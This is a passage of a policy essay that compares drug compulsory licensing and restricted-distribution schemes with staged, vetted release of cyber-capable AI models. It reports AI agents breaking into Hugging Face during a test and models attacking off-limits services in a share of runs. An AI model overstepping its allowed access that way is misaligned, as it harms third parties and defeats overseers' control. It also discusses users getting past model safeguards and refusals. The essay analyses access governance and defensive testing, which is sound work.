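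Brazil took two months to import efavirenz but 22 months to make it, when the government laboratory Farmanguinhos delivered its first tablets in March 2009. Production took this long even though Brazil had legal permission and the decree obliged Merck to hand over all the information needed to reproduce the drug. A patent is supposed to contain enough information for a skilled person to make the drug, but a manufacturer also has to learn how to make it cheaply, in bulk and to a constant quality. Cassier and Correa (2008) describe how Brazilian laboratories built up this knowledge for HIV drugs by copying existing products and trading what they learned with universities and one another. *Nationalizing Efavirenz* describes the consortium that public and private laboratories formed for efavirenz.

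The gap is wider for messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines. In October 2020 the American company Moderna promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, so other manufacturers did not need a compulsory licence for those patents. In June 2021 the WHO and its partners announced a programme in South Africa to develop an mRNA vaccine and teach companies in poorer countries to make it. Moderna did not share its manufacturing methods with the programme.

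Scientists at Afrigen, the Cape Town company at the centre of the programme, worked from published information instead, including the genetic sequence of Moderna's vaccine, which outside researchers had determined and posted online. By early 2022 Afrigen had made its first laboratory batches, so a capable team could reconstruct a good deal by itself. But Afrigen still had to scale up production and test the vaccine in people. Three years after the launch, the programme had no approved vaccine, and demand for COVID-19 vaccines had largely disappeared.

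### Medicines for approved users only

Some medicines are worth approving but too dangerous to sell in the ordinary way. Thalidomide causes severe birth defects, but it also treats a complication of leprosy and a cancer of the bone marrow. In 2007 the US Congress gave the FDA power to require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, or REMS, for such drugs. Under the strictest of these programmes, the manufacturer certifies doctors and pharmacies, enrols patients and requires a test before each supply, such as a pregnancy test for thalidomide.

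A REMS is the closest thing in medicine to trusted access. In both, the seller is a company with competitors, and it vets users, sets conditions, keeps records and can cut people off.

A generic manufacturer has to show that its copy acts in the body like the original, and it needs samples of the original to do so, typically 1,500 to 5,000 units by the FDA's estimate. It would normally buy them from a wholesaler. When a drug has restricted distribution, the wholesaler may be unable to sell, and the generic company must ask the original manufacturer, whose price it hopes to undercut. Some of those manufacturers refused. Actelion, which sold the lung drug bosentan, went to court in 2012 to establish that it had no duty to supply Apotex and others. In 2014 the generic company Mylan sued Celgene, the maker of thalidomide, and accused it of using safety as a pretext to withhold samples. Both cases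 were settled, so neither produced a final ruling on whether the manufacturers had a duty to supply samples.

By 2018 the FDA had received more than 150 inquiries from generic companies that could not get samples, although some of the drugs had no REMS and their makers had chosen to limit distribution. The 2007 law already forbade companies to use REMS restrictions to block or delay generics, but it gave generic companies no quick way to enforce the ban.

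Under the CREATES Act of 2019, a generic company can sue if the original manufacturer does not supply enough samples of its drug on commercially reasonable terms within 31 days of a proper request. If the drug is under a restrictive safety programme (REMS), the generic company must first obtain the FDA's authorisation, which depends on its precautions for handling the drug. If the generic company wins, the court must order the manufacturer to sell the samples and pay the company's legal costs. If the manufacturer had no legitimate business reason for the delay, the court must also award a sum large enough to deter others. The Act protects the manufacturer from liability if the generic company then handles the samples carelessly. The FDA, rather than the manufacturer, now decides whether a rival can handle the drug safely.

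Restrictions can also outlast their usefulness, as they did with clozapine. The drug helps people with schizophrenia when other drugs have failed. In rare cases it causes a dangerous fall in the white blood cells that fight infection, so US pharmacies could supply it only if the patient had recent blood tests on file. When the manufacturer, Sandoz, launched clozapine in the United States in 1990, it sold the drug only in a package with one company's blood-testing service, for nearly $9,000 a year. Competition authorities challenged the arrangement, and Sandoz gave it up.

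The record-keeping requirement lasted much longer. In November 2024 the FDA's outside advisers voted 14 to 1 that it was unnecessary. The agency stopped enforcing the programme in February 2025 and formally ended it that June. The FDA still considers the risk real and kept the warning and the advice to test patients' blood. But it concluded that the drug's benefits would outweigh its risks without the compulsory programme, which had made treatment harder to get.

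### The instruments side by side

| | Patent | Trade secret | Release licence | Compulsory licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants it? | A patent office | Nobody; the owner keeps the information secret, and courts punish theft | A public authority, such as a medicines regulator | A government, or in some countries a court |
| For what purpose? | To reward invention and publication | To protect a business advantage | To keep unsafe products from the public, or from some users | To let others use an invention, often to lower its price or increase supply |
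| What is disclosed? | How to carry out the invention, to everyone | Nothing | Evidence of safety, mainly to the authority | Usually nothing beyond the patent |
| How long does it last? | Usually 20 years from filing | As long as the secret holds | As long as the authority allows | As long as the purpose requires, within the life of the patent |
| How does it end? | It expires, the owner stops paying fees, or a court cancels it | Someone publishes the information, lawfully or not | It expires, or the authority withdraws it | It expires, its purpose ends, or the patent does |

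### Where the comparison fails

More copies of a medicine mostly help. Weber and Mills cite research that prices fall by 70% to 90% only when three or more generic companies compete, so a government that licenses one manufacturer has reason to license several. Some medicines, such as opioids, are exceptions, and governments control them under separate laws. A thief can do little harm to other people with stolen efavirenz, but a gang with a copy of the flaw-finding model has the same capability as the hospital, and every extra holder of the weights gives the gang another place to steal them from. Article 31 contains no test of the licensee's security because most inventions don't need one.

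Outsiders also face different obstacles in the two fields. Indian factories were already making efavirenz when Brazil issued its licence, and only the patent kept their tablets out. The hospital can't run the flaw-finding model because it lacks the weights and the computing, not because of a patent. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind most language models, in 2017, and Google has a US patent on it. A compulsory licence for that patent would let the hospital use the design but wouldn't give it a model.

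The mRNA programme is therefore a better comparison than efavirenz, but still an imperfect one. A vaccine maker that agrees to share its technology has to train another company's staff, perhaps for years, whereas an AI developer can transfer most of a model's value in one file, and the recipient needs little more than rented computers to use it.

AI developers rely heavily on secrecy, so there is often no patent to license. They keep secret the weights of their most restricted models, as well as the data and many of the methods used to make them. Unlike a patent, which eventually expires and leaves a public description, a trade secret can last indefinitely and never be disclosed. A government that wanted this information would have to order the developer to hand over something it has never published. Such compulsory access demands more of the developer than a compulsory licence does. Brazil's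 decree did include a duty to share information, but the penalty was a possible challenge to Merck's patents, which would not deter a company without patents.

Pushing developers towards patents for the sake of disclosure would also be unwise, because a gang can read a patent as easily as a hospital can. Disclosure can be dangerous enough that a 1951 law lets the US government order an inventor to keep a patent application secret for reasons of national security. The patent office then withholds the patent for as long as the order lasts.

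The timescales also differ. A 20-year patent leaves room for slow procedures. Brazil's first delivery came about eight months after talks began and 69 days after the declaration of public interest. If vetted defenders have a head start of about six months, a process as fast as Brazil's would use up all of it, or more than a third without the negotiations.

### What carries over

Article 31 lets a government override a patent owner's power to refuse use while preserving the owner's right to payment. In Brazil, Merck could no longer block generics but was still entitled to payment. A government could likewise let an AI developer charge for hosted access to a model while limiting its freedom to turn users away. It could not copy the royalty rates, though. The Indian tablets cost Merck nothing to make, so even 1.5% was income. A developer that hosts a model pays for the computing behind every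 request, and a fair price has to cover at least that. Canada's experience supports setting the price by a formula fixed in advance.

Limiting a licence to a specific purpose is also worth carrying over to AI. Brazil's licence covered one public programme, and Canada's covered a set number of tablets for one country. The hospital's permission could likewise cover only its own systems, with an end date and an independent body to hear complaints. Under hosted access, the developer can check requests against those terms, but once the hospital has the weights, the developer has to trust it to follow them.

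Abbott's reaction in Thailand shows the risk a government takes when it issues a compulsory licence. Thailand could override the patent on a drug already in use, but it could not make Abbott launch new drugs there. Stronger AI models come out every few months, so a developer's threat to withhold its next model would carry more weight than a similar threat from a drug company.

The history of REMS applies most directly to AI. Vetting buyers may be necessary for safety and also protect the seller from competition. A developer that sells its own code-scanning product has a commercial reason to keep its strongest model from a rival scanner, however good the rival's security is. The CREATES Act dealt with this conflict of interest by giving the safety judgement to the FDA and setting a deadline for supply. This carried little risk because the rival received a fixed quantity of the drug, such as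 a few thousand capsules. An AI developer can similarly limit what a rival receives if it hosts the model, but not if it hands over the weights.

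## Releasing a capability in stages

An AI developer can widen access to a dangerous capability in stages, much as a drug company usually tries a new medicine on a few dozen people, then a few hundred, then several thousand, and stops if the results are bad. Volunteers in a drug trial accept the risk and can report side effects, but the flaw-finding model mostly endangers people who never use it, such as the hospital's patients, and a gang will not report that its attack worked. The developer therefore has to decide in advance what to look for at each stage and how to find it.

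### The procedure

The developer starts by testing the model with its safeguards off, to see what a user could do after getting past them, and with them on, to see what an ordinary customer gets. The results can be very different. With its production safeguards off, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, an exploit-writing test, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*. The public version will review code for security but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits.

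A perfect score also means that the test is too easy to measure the next model. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would break into its hardened network, and that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on the first try. A developer that ties its restrictions to a hard test should expect to need them sooner than it planned.

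The developer then chooses the first group to receive access. It should be small enough to watch closely and include people whose fixes protect many others. When a browser maker repairs a flaw, every hospital that installs the update benefits without having used the model. But hospitals also run old or custom-built systems that no large software company maintains, so they need their own access later.

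Before the first group starts, the developer should write down the conditions for giving the next group access, in terms an outsider could check. One condition might be that hired testers fail to get a working exploit out of the public version in 1,000 attempts. Even if every attempt failed, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence, and a gang can make more than 1,000 attempts. The estimate also assumes that the testers use the methods a gang would use. Another condition might be that the makers of the most widely used software released their patches at least a month ago. The plan should also set a review date and name an event that would bring it forward, such as the appearance of an equivalent open-weight model.

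In the interval, defenders find and fix flaws while the developer studies how they use the model and repairs its safeguards. The developer then widens access, holds it where it is, or withdraws it. OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing after determining that the model could reach the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A model at that level could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

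### What changes from one stage to the next

| Stages differ by | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| User | Claude Mythos Preview, for about 50 organisations and then about 150 more | A vetted user may be dishonest or lose control of an account |
| Strength of safeguards | Claude Fable for everyone, Claude Mythos for vetted users | Someone may get past the safeguards |
| Size of model | GPT-2, in four sizes | A small model may reveal little about the dangers of a large one |
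| Time | GLM-5.3, whose developer held back the weights for two weeks | Waiting achieves nothing unless defenders use the time |

Developers usually combine these. A hospital might get a filtered model today, an unfiltered one after vetting, and a newer unfiltered one two months later.

Dividing a release by safeguard strength has a large advantage because most customers don't want exploits. They can use the model's other abilities immediately, and only the people who need the dangerous one have to wait. But this approach relies on filters more than other ways of staging a release do, because if the filters fail, every customer gets the dangerous capability at once.

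Model size is a less useful guide to what a model can do than it was in 2019. Developers can now train a fairly small model to do well at one kind of task, and they can give any model more time to work on a problem. A developer that releases models in stages by size should test each size on the dangerous task itself.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI made the first well-known staged release of a language model in 2019, with GPT-2. The model continued whatever text a user typed, often for several convincing paragraphs. OpenAI trained it in four sizes, with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters. On 14 February it published the weights of the smallest and withheld the others. It feared that people would use the largest model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and phishing messages. It set no criteria for releasing the rest, but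 said it would discuss the strategy publicly again in six months.

OpenAI published the second-smallest version of GPT-2 in May 2019 and gave research partners access to the two larger ones. It released the third on 20 August and the full model on 5 November, almost nine months after the first announcement. In deciding on the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how soon others might copy the work, and how much demand there was for good uses. It also looked for misuse, partly by watching online forums where people with few resources might discuss it.

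Four universities studied the larger models during the interval. Cornell tested how credible people found the models' text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise a model's output after retraining.

The Cornell survey was most directly relevant to the decision to release the full model. People gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the third size and 6.07 for the second. The small increase over the third size made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. The Middlebury researchers found that they could retrain GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but did not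 consider it accurate enough to use alone. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published a 1.5-billion-parameter copy that they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Anyone could therefore download a similar model during the last 75 days of the staged release, while OpenAI was still withholding its own.

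The lack of misuse doesn't show whether the staging helped, because it is equally consistent with the delay giving people time to prepare and with GPT-2 never being very dangerous. By the end of the interval, OpenAI had measurements and a detector that it did not have in February. But every stage put weights on the internet, so if the 774-million-parameter model had turned out to be harmful, OpenAI could only have withheld the next one.

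### From staged weights to differential access

For its next model, GPT-3, OpenAI kept the weights and offered access through an API from June 2020. Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, named this approach in *Structured access* (2022). Under structured access, a developer lets people interact with a model without giving them a copy. Shevlane argues that the developer must limit how people use the model and stop them from getting round those limits by modifying or reproducing the model. Hosted access helps with both, although distillation can still undermine the second.

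Structured access let developers reverse a staged release. It also gave them more power over everyone else, since researchers who want to examine a model closely must ask the company that made it. Solaiman, lead author on OpenAI's 2019 report about the GPT-2 release, addressed this trade-off in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, which describes six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable and fully open. A more open release lets more people audit a model and build on it, but gives the developer less control over risk. On this view, a staged release can stop at any level and need not reach published weights. Developers of restricted cyber models have so far stopped at hosted access.

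Both proposals are mainly about how much access to give. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, concentrates on who should get it first. It recommends "differential access", in which developers shape access to cyber capabilities so that defenders benefit more than attackers. It describes three approaches, each meant for a higher level of risk than the last. Under Promote Access, a developer encourages wide use and helps defenders adopt the capability. Under Manage Access, it gives some users more access than others. Under Deny by Default, it refuses nearly everyone, but still looks for a safe way to serve some defenders, because attackers may eventually get something similar.

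The institute also asks developers to consider a defender's role and its maturity, meaning its ability to use the capability well and keep it secure. These considerations can conflict for a hospital. An attack there could kill people, which is a reason to give the hospital access early. But it may have only a few security staff, who could struggle to check the model's findings or protect the account. A developer could resolve this by giving the unfiltered model to a security firm that works for many hospitals, or by giving the hospital a finished scanning product.

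Differential access helps only if defenders use their access to make repairs faster than attackers use theirs to mount attacks, and the access rules do not guarantee this.

### Mythos Preview, Glasswing and Fable 5

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, with the stated aim of giving the defenders of critical software a head start. The company named eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. These partners and other organisations made up a first group of roughly 50.

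None of the named partners is a hospital, but most supply software, chips or security products to many others, so their repairs could reach people far outside the group. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model (Quartz, 2026). The credits make it cheaper to look for flaws, but someone still has to write, test and install the patches.

For the first time, Anthropic published a model card, a document that describes a model's abilities and risks, for a model that was not on sale. It announced no plans for a commercial release, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Outsiders could therefore read in the 244-page card why Anthropic was restricting the model, but they had no release date or public test to plan around.

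Anthropic first widened access on 2 June, eight weeks after the launch, by inviting about 150 more organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes several weeks of work beforehand with the partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's requirements before joining.

Later in June, Anthropic began to restrict access based on a model's safeguards. It released Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, to the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which lacked them, to vetted partners. Both were in the same class as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous to sell about two months earlier. Ordinary customers could now buy most of that class's capabilities. The US government interrupted both releases within days, but later allowed Anthropic to restore them.

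The unfiltered model has spread much more slowly. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page includes its June announcement that only a small group of vetted partners could use Mythos 5, "with a goal of opening up more broadly in the future". Mythos 5.1, which followed, was still limited to a small set of vetted organisations. In October Anthropic folded Glasswing into a programme with three tiers of access. This did widen access, but a hospital cannot tell from a goal of opening up "in the future" what Anthropic is waiting for.

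### From GPT-6 Cyber to GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to organisations in its Daybreak programme on 3 September, and paying ChatGPT users and API customers were to follow within days. It planned to open the advanced cyber work separately, first to a group of testers and then to defenders in the Daybreak Blue tier.

On 5 November OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised vulnerability research. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reports that access began with a small group of approved customers in the Daybreak Red tier, whose API requests must by default come from approved networks. OpenAI said it would extend the model to all Daybreak Red customers over the coming weeks. At the same time, it began to open the previous cyber model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, released 87 days earlier, to everyone in that tier. A developer can repeat this arrangement with each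 new model, giving the newest one to a few users while a larger group moves up to the one before.

OpenAI also tested whether the new model stays within its assigned task, which matters because the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test in July. OpenAI gave the model a hard assignment and surrounded it with services that were easy to break into but off limits. GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked one of these services in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%, which fell to zero when safety instructions were added. OpenAI did not present this result as a condition for widening access, but a result like this would make a good one because it is a number and another laboratory could try to reproduce it.

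Twelve days after GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on general sale. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that they were available from 17 November through the API and on several paid plans. The trade publication PYMNTS concluded that the new models have the cyber capabilities OpenAI had just restricted, and that banks must assume attackers now have the same tools as defenders. If so, vetted users had these capabilities for less than two weeks before they went on general sale.

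PYMNTS is probably right that the underlying capability is comparable. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* quotes OpenAI as rating the ChatGPT version of GPT-6.2 at the critical level for cybersecurity, the same as GPT-6 Cyber. Irregular, an AI security laboratory, had found GPT-6 Cyber and the ordinary GPT-6 Astra broadly comparable, although GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. In OpenAI's August tests, GPT-5.6 Sol even wrote better vulnerability reports than GPT-5.6-Cyber, which had been trained from it. The main difference is that the cyber models carry out requests that the general models refuse.

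The further claim, that attackers can use these capabilities, depends on what the public GPT-6.2 refuses. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, which draws on The Guardian, reports OpenAI's response that the public version has stricter limits than the one AISI tested and that users need separate vetting for the cyber functions. PYMNTS does not mention these limits. OpenAI has an interest in describing its safeguards as strong, so its statement doesn't prove that they work. But AISI tested models without those safeguards, so a bank should not assume that any subscriber could get the same results.

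The most useful evidence would be the share of advanced cyber requests that the public GPT-6.2 completes, both when users ask directly and when they try to trick it. OpenAI published such a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol in August. A bank or hospital should look for the equivalent figure in the safeguards chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) before it decides that the head start is over.

If the safeguards hold, the head start has continued past 17 November and will last until attackers find a reliable way around them or get an equivalent model elsewhere. AISI thinks open-weight models may reach comparable cyber capability in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test*.

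### What a head start is worth

In a simple model for comparing intervals, defenders know of a fixed set of flaws and fix half of those remaining every 60 days. After *t* days, the share they have fixed is 1 − 0.5^(*t*/60).

| Head start | Share fixed | Share left |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 15% | 85% |
| 60 days | 50% | 50% |
| 120 days | 75% | 25% |
| 210 days | 91% | 9% |

Fourteen days is slightly longer than the time between GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.2. The 120- and 210-day intervals are close to the ends of AISI's estimate that open-weight models lag by four to seven months in cyber skills. The 60-day figure is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic, and a real decision needs a measured rate.

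Under these assumptions, defenders fix 29% of the flaws in the first 30 days but only about 7% between day 120 and day 150. A month of paperwork at the start still sets defenders back when attackers get the capability on a fixed date. With a head start of 120 days, a defender who waits 30 days for approval has 90 days left and fixes 65% of the flaws instead of 75%. If the head start is only 14 days, the same defender fixes nothing before attackers get the capability.

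Fixing flaws faster can also make up for having less time. If defenders halved the remaining flaws every 30 days instead of every 60, they would fix 94% in 120 days instead of 240. Paying for more maintainers may therefore do as much as keeping the gang out for another four months, without denying anyone access.

The model leaves out several things that would make the results worse. Some flaws are in equipment that nobody maintains, and if these were a fifth of the total, defenders would fix only 60% in 120 days and 73% in 210. Hospitals also need time to install a patch after the maker releases it, and programmers keep adding new flaws.

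The share of flaws fixed also does not equal the reduction in danger. A hospital that started with 20 exploitable flaws would still have about two after 210 days, and a gang may need only one. The remaining flaws might be minor if defenders fixed the worst first, or they might be the hardest to repair. A developer should therefore ask defenders which flaws they have fixed, as well as how many.

### How staged releases fail

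A developer that doesn't state what it is waiting for can keep a restriction long after it has stopped helping, as the FDA did with clozapine, or drop it when a competitor starts winning its customers. In both cases outsiders can't tell whether the evidence changed or only the company's interests. Anthropic had good reason not to promise a date for Mythos Preview, because it could not know when its safeguards would be ready, but it could have published the test they had to pass.

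Conditions can also be too rigid. A developer might meet every condition on its list and then discover a danger that the list doesn't cover. It should still be able to delay the release, but it should publish its reason and set a new review date. Otherwise it could delay indefinitely even after meeting all its conditions.

Sometimes few defenders use the interval before it ends. A hospital might receive access on the first day, then spend six weeks getting its lawyers and managers to agree to let an AI model examine patient systems. The developer would list it as a protected defender even though it had not run any scans. The developer can check its logs for inactive accounts and ask why they are inactive. It might then offer help, or give the place to someone on the waiting list. It should also find out whether maintainers can keep up with the reports they receive, because if they can't,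 admitting more people to look for flaws will lengthen the queue of unfixed ones.

A rival can also release first, as the Brown graduates did in 2019. A developer in that position should check what the rival has released. If the rival has released open weights that can do the dangerous task, the developer should admit defenders as fast as it can while still refusing suspicious requests. If the rival offers a hosted model with working safeguards, there may still be time, and releasing immediately to match the rival would waste it.

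Developers can reduce this pressure by following similar procedures. In 2019, Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington adopted staged releases like OpenAI's. In September 2026, Google gave vetted defenders access to Gemini 4 Argon first, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done with their own models. But a developer in a country where the others have no influence may not follow these procedures.

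## Deciding which users to admit

A developer that gives vetted defenders access to a capability before other users has to decide who counts as a defender. It judges the person asking, because a hospital and a criminal gang can send the same request.

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on 5 February 2026. Users who proved their identity could do security work that the company's filters would otherwise interrupt (OpenAI, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). Research teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join a separate, invitation-only programme.

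### How the programme grew

In April OpenAI added tiers that gave more capable tools to users who passed stricter checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reports that the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. OpenAI still had to choose who went first, and it began the top tier with vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

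OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the levels differed in practice that May. OpenAI asked for an exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. Even with that access, GPT-5.5 refused to run the exploit against a live website, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, accepted the request and broke into a test service.

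The Daybreak tiers followed in August, with Blue for everyday defence and Red for exploit work and penetration testing. GPT-5.5-Cyber had completed only 57.3% of advanced requests in OpenAI's test, and researchers had complained about its refusals. Since November, Red customers have needed additional approval to use GPT-6 Cyber.

### From application to appeal

If the hospital's security team applies, it first has to prove its identity. An individual goes through an identity check, while an enterprise may apply to OpenAI as an organisation. OpenAI lists common reasons why its checks fail, including expired or blurry documents, a selfie that does not match the photograph, and technical faults. Many refusals may therefore have nothing to do with whether the applicant is dangerous. A valid passport also does not show what its holder intends to do.

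Second, applicants must prove their purpose. On the application form, organisations give details of the organisation, a contact person, any relationship with OpenAI and the planned use, and they must accept legal terms. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* also requires applicants to answer further questions before and after admission. OpenAI concedes that these measures will not prevent all misuse.

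A criminal gang can write a plausible description of defensive work, so the best evidence is something the applicant cannot produce alone. If a hospital applies, the developer could call its published number and ask it to prove that it controls its web domain. A firm that tests other people's systems could show a signed contract naming those systems. An independent researcher with no employer or client could point to past vulnerability reports that software makers have credited.

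The third step protects the account after approval. OpenAI requires individual members to use a hardware security key, a device that must be present at sign-in, so a stolen password is not enough. A passkey saved on a phone does not count. OpenAI first said this rule would start on 1 September, but its help page for Daybreak gives existing members until 1 October. Under the rules announced in May, an organisation could instead attest that its single sign-on, the shared login for its work services, resists phishing. Organisations using GPT-6 Cyber through the API must also connect from approved network addresses.

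Even after approval, members may work only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test, and OpenAI still blocks credential theft and malware deployment. API access covers a named project, so the hospital can keep the permissive model away from the rest of its staff.

A model cannot tell from a web address whether the user has permission to attack the site. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, OpenAI's newest safeguards address this by checking whether the model's behaviour matches the user's authorisation. They also limit requests that could severely harm essential services. The authorisation checks are only as reliable as the authorisation on file. A hospital, for example, should be able to register its own network ranges and need separate approval for anything outside them.

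Logging creates a conflict for a hospital, because the developer wants records of what users do and the hospital wants to keep patient data private. Some API customers have Zero Data Retention, under which OpenAI does not keep their data in the ordinary way. These customers must set up Private Safety Processing before they can use GPT-6 Cyber. The name suggests automated checks that leave the data private, but a hospital should ask what the company examines and who can see it. The hospital can also keep its own log of which employee used the model, on which system, and who approved the work.

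Once approved, individual members still lose access if they turn off the required account security or no longer have an eligible paid plan. To regain access, they have to fix the problem and apply again, and the new application may fail. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a member describes losing access in July because a subscription had lapsed. The member bought a new one and tried several times to reverify, but the application page showed a prompt to try again each time, with no approval or clear refusal.

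OpenAI also withdrew Daybreak Blue access from some individuals by mistake, because of a fault in its verification process. The company apologised on its help page, but those affected had to reapply under the current requirements, with no guarantee of success.

Refused applicants have had little recourse. In another forum thread, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher passed the document check but was still told that the account was ineligible or the identity unverified. OpenAI's support staff replied that they could not override or explain the result, and that the programme did not support "retries or appeals". The researcher said that Anthropic had approved their application instantly, and that a teammate got into OpenAI's programme after trying different devices. Two forum posts are too few to establish how often this happens. OpenAI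 now lets some applicants try again, but support staff still cannot overturn a decision or give details of the checks behind it.

### Invitation instead of application

Anthropic chose the initial partners for Project Glasswing, while OpenAI invited defenders to apply. When a model is new and its safeguards are untested, choosing partners lets the developer spend days checking each organisation and avoid receiving many applications it would have to refuse.

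A hospital that is never invited has not formally been refused, so it has no decision to challenge and may not know what it missed. Reputation and existing business contacts can also outweigh need. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* reports that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, presented its approach as a way to reach more organisations, such as local water utilities. OpenAI put government applicants through the same vetting as commercial customers, according to a source familiar with the process.

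The two companies now differ less in how they admit users. Users can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, and OpenAI chose which Red customers would get GPT-6 Cyber first. A developer could reasonably start by invitation and open applications a few weeks later, provided it announces the opening date and entry requirements at the start.

### What a check can and cannot do

Suppose 100,000 people apply and 100 of them are malicious. A check stops 95% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the others. It admits 5 malicious users and turns away 4,995 legitimate ones. About 98% of the people it refuses are legitimate, even though the check is right 95% of the time, because legitimate applicants far outnumber malicious ones.

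The numbers are illustrative, since developers do not know how many of their applicants are malicious. Changing one or two of the assumptions gives these results:

| Malicious applicants | Share of them stopped | Share of others refused | Malicious users admitted | Legitimate applicants turned away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 5% | 5 | 4,995 |
| 100 | 80% | 5% | 20 | 4,995 |
| 100 | 99% | 5% | 1 | 4,995 |
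| 100 | 95% | 1% | 5 | 999 |
| 100 | 99% | 20% | 1 | 19,980 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 5% | 50 | 4,950 |

Better evidence can improve both rates at once. A developer that only becomes more suspicious will usually admit fewer malicious users but reject more legitimate applicants. Going from the first row to the fifth keeps out four more malicious users and turns away 14,985 more legitimate applicants, or about 3,750 for each malicious user. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage one malicious user could do and how much protection the rejected legitimate applicants would lose.

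If a gang applies repeatedly under new names, and each application has an independent 5% chance of success, it has about even odds of getting in by the fourteenth attempt. This is a good reason to limit retries by the same people and to look for connections between applications, but not to deny a second attempt to somebody whose photograph was blurred.

OpenAI also vets users of GPT-Rosalind, its model for life-science research. Admitting one malicious biologist might be far worse than admitting one malicious hacker, because a software maker can sometimes repair a flaw within days, whereas a vaccine against a new pathogen would take much longer. That could justify the stricter check in the fifth row for the most dangerous biological work. The developer can limit the burden of this check by exempting ordinary research, such as reading papers or analysing harmless proteins.

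In biology, institutions can help prove a user's purpose, because many have safety committees that approve laboratory work. A developer could ask a committee to confirm the project and the organisms involved. But this favours established universities, so a small company or a laboratory in a poorer country might need another way to prove its purpose.

Even a very good admission check has to be followed by monitoring, because a member may turn malicious after being admitted, or a thief may take over the account. Suppose that, in the first row of the table, monitoring flags four of the five malicious users and 1% of the 94,905 legitimate ones. Of the 953 flagged accounts, 949 would belong to legitimate users. If the developer closed them all automatically, it would cut off hundreds of defenders, perhaps in the middle of an attack. It would do better to pause the suspicious action, have a person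 review the account, and ask the customer's security contact whether the work is authorised.

The developer should measure these rates instead of assuming them. It can hire people to apply with false but realistic identities and count how many get in. To estimate wrongful refusals, it can have experienced staff review a random sample of rejected applications again with more evidence, since counting complaints would miss applicants who give up without complaining.

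### How admission goes wrong

A stolen account is dangerous because it has already passed every check. Warning signs include sign-ins from a new country, a sudden jump in use, and requests about systems unrelated to the hospital. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) lists protection against stolen credentials among the model's safeguards. Hardware keys and approved network addresses make theft much harder, but a thief who controls a computer inside the hospital may still get past them.

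Members who sell their access are harder to stop, because they can hand over the key with the account or pass on requests for a fee. The five malicious users in the calculation could therefore serve many more people. An account used by many strangers may be active day and night and jump between unrelated targets. Some buyers may want to imitate the model instead of hacking with it. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI is seeing more attempts by groups to distil its models.

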